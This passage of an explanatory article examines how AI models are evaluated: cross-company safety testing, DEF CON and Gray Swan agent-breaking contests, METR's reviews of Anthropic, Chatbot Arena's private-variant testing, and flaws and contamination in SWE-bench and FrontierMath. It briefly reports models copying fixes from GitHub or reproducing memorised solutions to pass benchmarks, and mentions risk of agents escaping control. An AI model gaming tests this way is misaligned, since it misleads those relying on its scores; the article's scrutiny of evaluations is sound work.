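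OpenAI and Anthropic together chose which models to include, though neither could choose the tests its rival ran. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* pointed out that Anthropic hadn't tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released shortly before the results came out. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved in several of the areas where Anthropic found problems, but the exercise couldn't confirm that.

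The exercise was still useful because it found problems that a company might not look for in its own model. OpenAI said some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside its own priorities, such as whether a model would report a user's crimes to the authorities. A rival has less reason to avoid awkward subjects, although these two were cooperating and each knew the other would publish too.

### Events, competitions and company-run testing

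Public events let outsiders choose more of the attacks. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. The organisers wrote a list of challenges and gave visitors 50 minutes per session. AI companies supplied the models but didn't control what visitors typed. Short sessions with a mixed crowd are good for finding problems that ordinary users might run into, but they will probably miss an attack that takes a specialist a week to develop.

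Prizes attract more persistent attackers because they give people a reason to keep going after early failures. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a competition with the UK AI Security Institute in which entrants earned money by breaking AI agents. The organisers, not the developers, set the targets. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 worked, a little over 3%. If each attempt independently had that chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

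When a developer invites outsiders to test a model before release, it usually decides who gets access, to which version and for how long, even if the testers choose the attacks. Anthropic brought in outside testers for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, but Mowshowitz thought the testing had ended too soon.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used its own methods to test three Anthropic models for misaligned behaviour, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Testing before release is more useful than testing afterwards, because the developer can still fix what the testers find. But it depends on the developer's permission, and a tester that wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish a harsh result. A legal right of access, which a later section covers, would reduce that pressure.

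### Why developers keep control

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Publishing successful attacks would also give attackers instructions, at least until the developer fixed the weaknesses.

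Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, an early statement of the company's approach, describes its red-teaming data as costly to produce. Anthropic gave the data away, and others downloaded one set hundreds of thousands of times. Sharing attacks saves other developers money, but once they have trained their models on the set, a low success rate for those attacks is weak evidence that the models will resist new ones.

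The developer's knowledge of its system matters too. Anthropic may have underrated OpenAI's reasoning models because it ran them in unfamiliar software. In a test of dangerous abilities, that kind of mistake could make a model look safer than it is.

These are better reasons to keep some details private and help outsiders set up their tests than to let the developer choose the goals or decide when testing stops. An outside group could make those decisions, accept technical help, and keep successful attacks private until the developer had fixed the problems.

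### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has recently had unusually close access to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team equipment and space in its offices but kept the right to require some redactions. METR was there to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not to do red-teaming. The speedup matters for safety because it leaves less time to develop safeguards.

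METR's staff spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

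The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny says METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

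In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had been more cautious, saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version that METR read put the central estimate just below 2 but said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording is consistent with 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

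In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

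Redacting the evidence resembles dropping questions once the results are known, except that METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it and could take it into account. The redactions limited only what the public could check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

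Earlier reviews give some reason to trust the arrangement. METR (2025) saw an earlier Anthropic report with and without its redactions and judged that they were justified on balance. METR has also criticized Anthropic publicly. In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample.

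The terms have varied, though. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic had the right to veto their review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones the company accepts. It is much better if the company can only redact and must let the reviewer say that it did, because readers at least know that something is missing.

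Reports can also be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text. That report was about the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. Data on the speed of research is probably more valuable to competitors, which may explain why Anthropic removed so much more of it in November.

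Others could still draw conclusions from the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. The policy defines the threshold as twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. On 10 November, five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

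## Chatbot Arena: prompts from the public, entries chosen by developers

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026.

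Like the crowd at DEF CON, Arena's visitors write their own prompts. They also judge the answers. AI companies therefore don't choose the questions, but a company can test several versions of a model in private and publish the result of only one. This is tempting because so much money is at stake. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were using the scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

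### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and estimates it from all the votes together:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's strength − B's strength))

This is the Rasch model with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty. Arena scales the ratings so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, as in MathDuels. A 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time, not counting ties.

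The formula can rank two models that visitors never compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A would usually beat C. This works only if a chain of comparisons connects all the models and the comparisons test the same abilities. The second condition is hard to meet because visitors change what they ask.

### What visitors ask

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The topics are still uneven, and they cite a count of 33,000 released conversations in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

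As in OpenAI's tutor test, the mix of prompts can decide which model does better. If model A beats model B on 60% of programming prompts and 45% of other prompts, it ranks below B when a fifth of the prompts are about programming and above B when half of them are.

Models that leave the site early keep a rating based on the older mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated battles among four models and shifted the prompts from one kind of task to another. When one model left halfway through, the final order changed even among the three that stayed. They also found that 205 of the real site's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, though the organisers listed only 47 as retired.

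Separate rankings by language or subject partly solve this problem. Someone who needs a model for Chinese can look at the Chinese leaderboard, although it has fewer votes and therefore more random error. But separate rankings don't determine how much Chinese should count in the overall ranking.

Analysts can adjust for style by adding a term to the formula, such as one for the difference in length between the two answers. They can then estimate how much visitors favour long answers and subtract that advantage. The adjustment doesn't distinguish between long answers that won because of padding and those that won because they were more complete. It also misses unmeasured habits, such as flattering the visitor, and doesn't make up for the absence of questions that visitors never ask.

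### Did Meta test 27 variants?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is best known for its claim that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. To count them, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models about their identity. They attributed 27 models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 Meta variants appeared only on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43.

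The published list does contain 27 names, but the evidence for some is weak. One variant identified itself as Meta's 73 times, while seven with similar code names did so only 18 times in total. These answers can also be misleading. Two Nvidia models answered that they were built on Llama, and some of Arena's own experimental entries answered that they were ChatGPT. The 27 could therefore include another company's Llama-based model.

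The count is probably about right. The organisers know the true number, and their detailed reply to the paper doesn't dispute the researchers' figure. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the figure but attributes it to "one provider". The count could be too low, since the researchers saw only about 150 battles a day.

Singh and colleagues couldn't measure how much Meta gained from testing variants privately, because they couldn't see the scores and the variants may have been candidates for more than one Llama 4 model.

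In a related and better documented case, the Llama 4 entry that Meta publicized had been customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison, the organizers said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the downloadable version to the Arena.

### The best of 27

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest rating, it is in effect choosing the luckiest set of prompts, because each variant has answered different prompts from different visitors. This is like an applicant taking the SAT 27 times and submitting only the best score.

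The chance that all 27 ratings fall below some level is the chance that one does, raised to the 27th power. That equals one half when the chance for one rating is about 97.5%. If the errors follow a normal curve, this level is 1.95 standard errors above the true rating. The highest rating averages about 2.0 standard errors above it. Singh and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln N) for N variants, which gives 2.6 for 27 and so overstates the gain.

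For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected gain from publishing the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

A gain of 13 points reflects a small difference in votes, since it makes an average model look as if it would win 51.8% of its battles with an equal. But where ratings are close together, it can move a model up several places. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The organisers object that this gap is within the normal margin of error. They are right, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from the error.

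Real variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each has 3,000 votes, their measured ratings would have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The best of 27 would then score about 42 points above the average variant. Luck accounts for 9% of the variance, so about 38 of those points would be a real advantage with Arena's visitors and 4 would be luck.

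This explains much of the disagreement over how large the effect is. In their summary of results, Singh and colleagues write that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but in the main text they write that 20 variants add about 50. Both figures come from simulations and depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so LMArena's figure is reasonable if the gain comes from luck alone.

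They also say that helping developers find their best model is good. That is fair if the chosen variant is also better for ordinary users. But a developer who picks the variant Arena's visitors like most may pass over one that is better at tasks those visitors rarely ask about.

### Who receives the prompts

Private testing also gives developers more data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt that model receives, so entering more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and all the fully open-source models combined 8.9%.

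LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data. That figure includes models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences have restrictions. Counting them raises Singh and colleagues' estimate to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues also report that some Google and OpenAI models appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with about 3% for models from the start-up Reka and the non-profit Allen AI. These figures exaggerate the usual difference because each is a developer's highest daily rate, taken from samples of only 100 to 200 battles. Picking the highest of many noisy results inflates these figures too.

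The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different amounts of the data to see whether it helped. They had GPT-4o judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
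| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's general-knowledge questions fell slightly. The training seems to have taught the model to do well on this kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable.

The organisers object that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. Its rankings have closely matched Arena's, but they could diverge for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that such data can help, but weak evidence of how many points a leading model would gain on the live site.

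Some of the benefit could come from contamination, because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company that trains on one month's prompts will already have seen some of the next month's.

### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the organisers were defending their own rules.

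They disagree about whether every developer had the same opportunity. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several. The organisers say that any developer could, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But they promised to state explicitly in future that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old wording wasn't clear enough.

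The organisers add that they tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere entered its variants as part of their study and had never tested privately before.

The main dispute is about the unpublished scores. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the result of every private test and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has changed other rules but adopted neither proposal. The table compares the policy from LMArena (2025) with the current one, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

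| | May 2025 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on private variants | None stated | None stated |
| Who sees the results of private tests | The developer | The developer |
| When Arena marks a new score as provisional | If the developer tested more than 10 models in parallel | If any of the votes came before release |
| Fresh votes needed to remove the label | 2,000 | "Enough" |
| Data released to the public | All votes behind the leaderboard, from July 2025 | A fraction of the data |

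Marking every score that relies on votes cast before release is an improvement, because a developer who tests nine variants also benefits from luck. If those votes still count, new votes remove that benefit only gradually. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, a lucky gain of 13 points would shrink to about 8. Counting only votes cast after release would remove it completely.

The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also addresses the problem Llama 4 exposed. A developer who wants a score listed before a model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the model Arena tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public model. The current rules keep this requirement.

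Developers have a reasonable case for keeping unreleased models anonymous, since a test can reveal their plans. But Arena could publish the number of variants behind each entry without revealing names or scores. Readers could then estimate how much luck had raised the entry's score.

### How few votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to put a different model first, and removing three changed one of the top five. In a smaller set of 3,355 comparisons, changing the top model required removing 92.

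Removing two votes can change the leader only when the top two models are almost exactly level, as these two versions of GPT-4 were. If a model has 3,000 votes, removing one loss to an equal opponent raises its rating by only about 0.12 points. The method also searches for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Arena allows for near-ties in its official ranks by counting only the models clearly ahead of each one, so the finding is mainly a reason not to name a winner from the raw ratings.

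Deliberate voting campaigns are a more serious threat, because they can add many votes for the same model. Singh and colleagues cite several studies which found that people could identify which model wrote an answer and use this to shift the rankings with few resources. They did not investigate this, partly because they lacked the raw data, so their paper doesn't show whether anyone has moved a real ranking this way. They warn that telling developers a variant's code name and when its test begins may make manipulation easier.

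The organisers screen for suspicious voters, block automated traffic and limit votes from any one internet address. They also delay publishing results to deal with problems first. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works, because the organisers remove suspicious votes before releasing the data.

### Selling tests to the companies it ranks

Arena now earns money from some of the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations based on human feedback to businesses and AI laboratories. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put the rate at $30 million in January. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

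When the project became a company, its founders promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a rating. The more likely risk is that Arena will hesitate to adopt rules its customers dislike, such as publishing every private score.

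## SWE-bench Verified and the tasks left out of the score

A developer can choose which version of its model to publish on Chatbot Arena, and it can also influence which tasks count on a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks. In 2024, OpenAI helped select the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely reported tests of AI programming. It left 23 of the tasks out of GPT-5's score in 2025, and in 2026 it advised other developers to stop using the benchmark.

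The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task gives a model the project's code and an "issue", which is a bug report or a request for a change. The model then writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests that decide whether the patch passes. Some tests check that the patch resolves the issue, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

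### Cutting the benchmark to 500 tasks

The project's developers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work. In one issue, a user reported that the scikit-learn library ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a patch had to display a warning with the same wording as the one in the original fix, although the user hadn't asked for a warning.

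OpenAI wanted a more accurate test partly for safety reasons. It was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and a test that understated their ability could hide a risk. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI and the benchmark's authors had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. A serious objection from any one reviewer was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% were removed. OpenAI chose the final 500 from the roughly 540 remaining, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could.

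GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how often it solved the tasks that the reviewers removed. Out of 1,000 typical SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4o would solve 160. About 317 of the 1,000 would pass the review, and it would solve about 105 of those. The other 55 solved tasks must be among the 683 removed, or about 8% of them. Many of the removed tasks may have been impossible, but some clearly weren't, and OpenAI accepted that the review was probably overzealous.

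The score could also have risen because the new set had a larger share of quick tasks. To check this, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would take a developer, and found that scores rose within the groups too. The reviewers didn't use any model's answers, so there was no own-vote penalty, and Li found no reliable change in the models' order.

### The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. According to a note, this score left out 23 of the 500 tasks, so GPT-5 solved about 357 of 477. Its score on all 500 depends on how it would have done on the other 23.

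| Omitted tasks solved | Total solved out of 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 71.5% |
| The same share as the other 477, about 17 | 374 | 74.9% |
| All 23 | 380 | 76.1% |

GPT-5's strongest rival that week was Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reported a score of 74.5% on all 500 tasks and noted that OpenAI's scores came from only 477. GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 omitted tasks to match that score. The published scores therefore don't show which model was ahead, and including all the tasks wouldn't have changed that, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

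OpenAI said it left these tasks out because their solutions did not reliably pass on its systems. That would be a legitimate reason, since a task that fails a correct solution can't measure a model's ability. OpenAI had also left out 23 tasks when it reported on GPT-4.1, an earlier model, so it probably didn't choose them to suit GPT-5. It published the full list, so anyone with Opus 4.1's results could calculate that model's score on the same 477 tasks.

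Other testers have had the same trouble. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the independent research group Epoch AI, says that Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 of the 500 tasks but used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484. The tasks it leaves out typically need internet access or depend on incompatible versions of software. It estimates that leaving them out would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

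Even so, OpenAI could have shown readers how much the missing tasks might matter. It had done so for GPT-4.1, reporting a score of 54.6% with 23 tasks left out and 52.1% with all 23 counted as failures.

A month after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced that the company had fixed the problem and now reported on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's score in that release was 72.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation*, which is within the range in the table but below Opus 4.1's score. If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 would have solved only about 7 of the 23 missing tasks. But scores also vary from run to run, so those tasks may not account for the whole drop of 2.1 points.

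The software that lets a model read files and run commands can affect its score more than the missing tasks do. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that a custom version of this software raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. That 7.9-point gain is larger than the 4.6-point gap between the lowest and highest scores in the table.

### Checking only the failures

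By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the tasks, so it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the original fix. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs. The other seven had various problems.

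If nobody could solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. That would explain the slowdown, and looking at failures was a sensible way to investigate it. But looking only at failures can't show whether the scores as a whole were too low, because tests can also accept patches that don't work.

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, for a score of 80%, but the tests wrongly rejected 30 correct patches and wrongly accepted 60 bad ones. The model's true score is 370 out of 500, or 74%. An auditor who checks only the failures will find the 30 correct patches and raise the score to 86%, which is further from the true score than the original 80%.

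A balanced audit would also sample the passes. The auditor could check all 100 failures and a random 100 of the 400 passes. On average, 15 of those 100 passes would be wrong, which implies about 60 among all 400, and the corrected score would be 74%. Ideally, the patches would come from several companies' models, and reviewers wouldn't know who wrote each patch or whether it passed.

Choosing tasks by o3's failures creates another bias, because it misses flawed tasks that o3 solves consistently but a rival doesn't. Dropping only the 82 tasks could therefore have favoured o3 and models like it. OpenAI avoided this by ceasing to report the benchmark instead of recalculating scores, and it recommended that other developers stop reporting it too.

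In 2025, Brand and Denain had also focused on failures. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, found 14 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's 82 tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain warned, though, that passing patches might contain bugs that the tests missed.

### How many passes were wrong

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for those bugs by running additional, AI-written tests on 11,041 patches that came from the top 30 systems and had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. An earlier attempt, *UTBoost* (2025), had found only 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, but these were enough to change 24.4% of the rankings.

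Some of the new tests may themselves be too strict. In Yu and colleagues' main example, the task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The original tests used only text passwords. The new test uses a password stored as a number, and 25 patches fail it. Whether those patches are wrong depends on whether a programmer should have anticipated a numeric password.

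In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) studied the opposite error. They had two AI models read all 500 tasks, including those that most systems solve, and flagged 23% for tests that were too strict. After an AI model loosened these tests, 61% of the 2,186 rejected patches they rechecked passed. Counting those patches would raise each of the top 30 systems' scores by 6.6 to 12 points.

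That probably overstates the correction, because loosening a test can also let bad patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches passed. Still, the difference between 61% and 29% suggests that many of the flagged tests were rejecting good patches.

Stricter tests in one study lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points, while looser tests in the other raised them by up to 12. The original scores might therefore have been roughly right on average, but this is far from certain because both corrections rely on tests written by AI.

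Human reviewers have found more wrongly accepted patches than wrongly rejected ones. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by AI models. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written patches that the projects had accepted. Some of their objections were about coding style, which the tests don't measure. They also reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one of those issues. That sample is too small to rule out the kind of problem OpenAI found.

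### Contamination and scores above 95%

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which wasn't clearly specified in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, which the model could have learned from the project's release notes.

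OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task. GPT-5 could see the original fix and had 15 turns to get each model to reproduce what it had memorized. A second model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't given away too much. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points that added to their scores.

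Contamination is especially helpful to a model on a flawed task. A programmer who understands the bug but has never seen the original fix is unlikely to guess an arbitrary function name, while a model that has memorized the fix can reproduce the name.

Scores have since passed the ceiling that OpenAI's audit implied. On 1 September 2026, the testing company Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed seven models at 95% or above. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI found flawed.

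The flawed tasks were therefore not impossible for the newest models. The tests could still be unfair, since a model can pass by remembering the original fix. It may also have become better at guessing what a project's developers would do. Aggarwal and Hu describe four tasks whose tests require an unstated choice, such as an exact error message. Nearly all the top systems pass them. The overall score doesn't show whether a model remembered the fix or guessed well. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because so many of them now score near the top.

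### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Pro's tasks are longer than Verified's, and OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in Pro.

A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 tasks. The author had chosen them at random, so the audit could find tests that were too lenient as well as too strict. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both its tests supplied one.

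OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in July, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This time it screened the whole benchmark and also looked for lenient tests, which human reviewers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. But the reviewers checked only the 286 tasks an automated filter had flagged, so they could have missed others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* noted that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

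*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the full benchmark, and an audit of only the failed tasks would have missed them all.

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They generally corrected the instructions and left the tests alone. After an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote a patch from the new version. The correction went into the benchmark only if that patch passed. They also discarded 33 tasks mainly because the tests were inadequate.

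On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and each task was solved by at least one of the 11 systems tested. To help find the faults, the researchers ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on all the original tasks, and an AI judge looked for reasonable patches that the tests had rejected. Any unfair tests that remain are therefore more likely to affect other models. The advantage is probably small, since Kimi K3 wasn't part of that check but scored 97.5%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.5%.

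The new version also blocks internet access while a model works, so the model can't look up the original fix. It can still reproduce a fix from its training data, because the projects and their fixes were public before the companies released these models.

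## FrontierMath and First Proof: two ways to commission hard mathematics problems

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so models may have seen the answers in training. New problems with unpublished answers avoid this, but experts have to write them, which takes time and money. OpenAI paid for one such mathematics test, FrontierMath. A group of mathematicians wrote another, First Proof, using questions from their own research.

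### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a number or another object that a program can check. At first, no model could solve more than 2% of them.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, in a test OpenAI ran itself. That day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which Epoch AI had not disclosed before.

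In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch AI was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it hadn't done so consistently, and many of them didn't know.

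### What OpenAI could see

Accounts of the held-out problems differ because Epoch AI had not settled its plan when people began asking about it. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI had kept a separate set of problems private, but also quoted Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying the set was still in development. Epoch AI later clarified that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

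In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer made the fair objection that this was not a real holdout, because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the problems. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI test o3 independently, but Epoch AI published its own result for the model in April 2025.

For Tier 4, a later set of exceptionally hard problems, Epoch AI withheld some of the statements too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact numbers for the private problems:

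| Set | Private problems | OpenAI has statement and solution | OpenAI has statement only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

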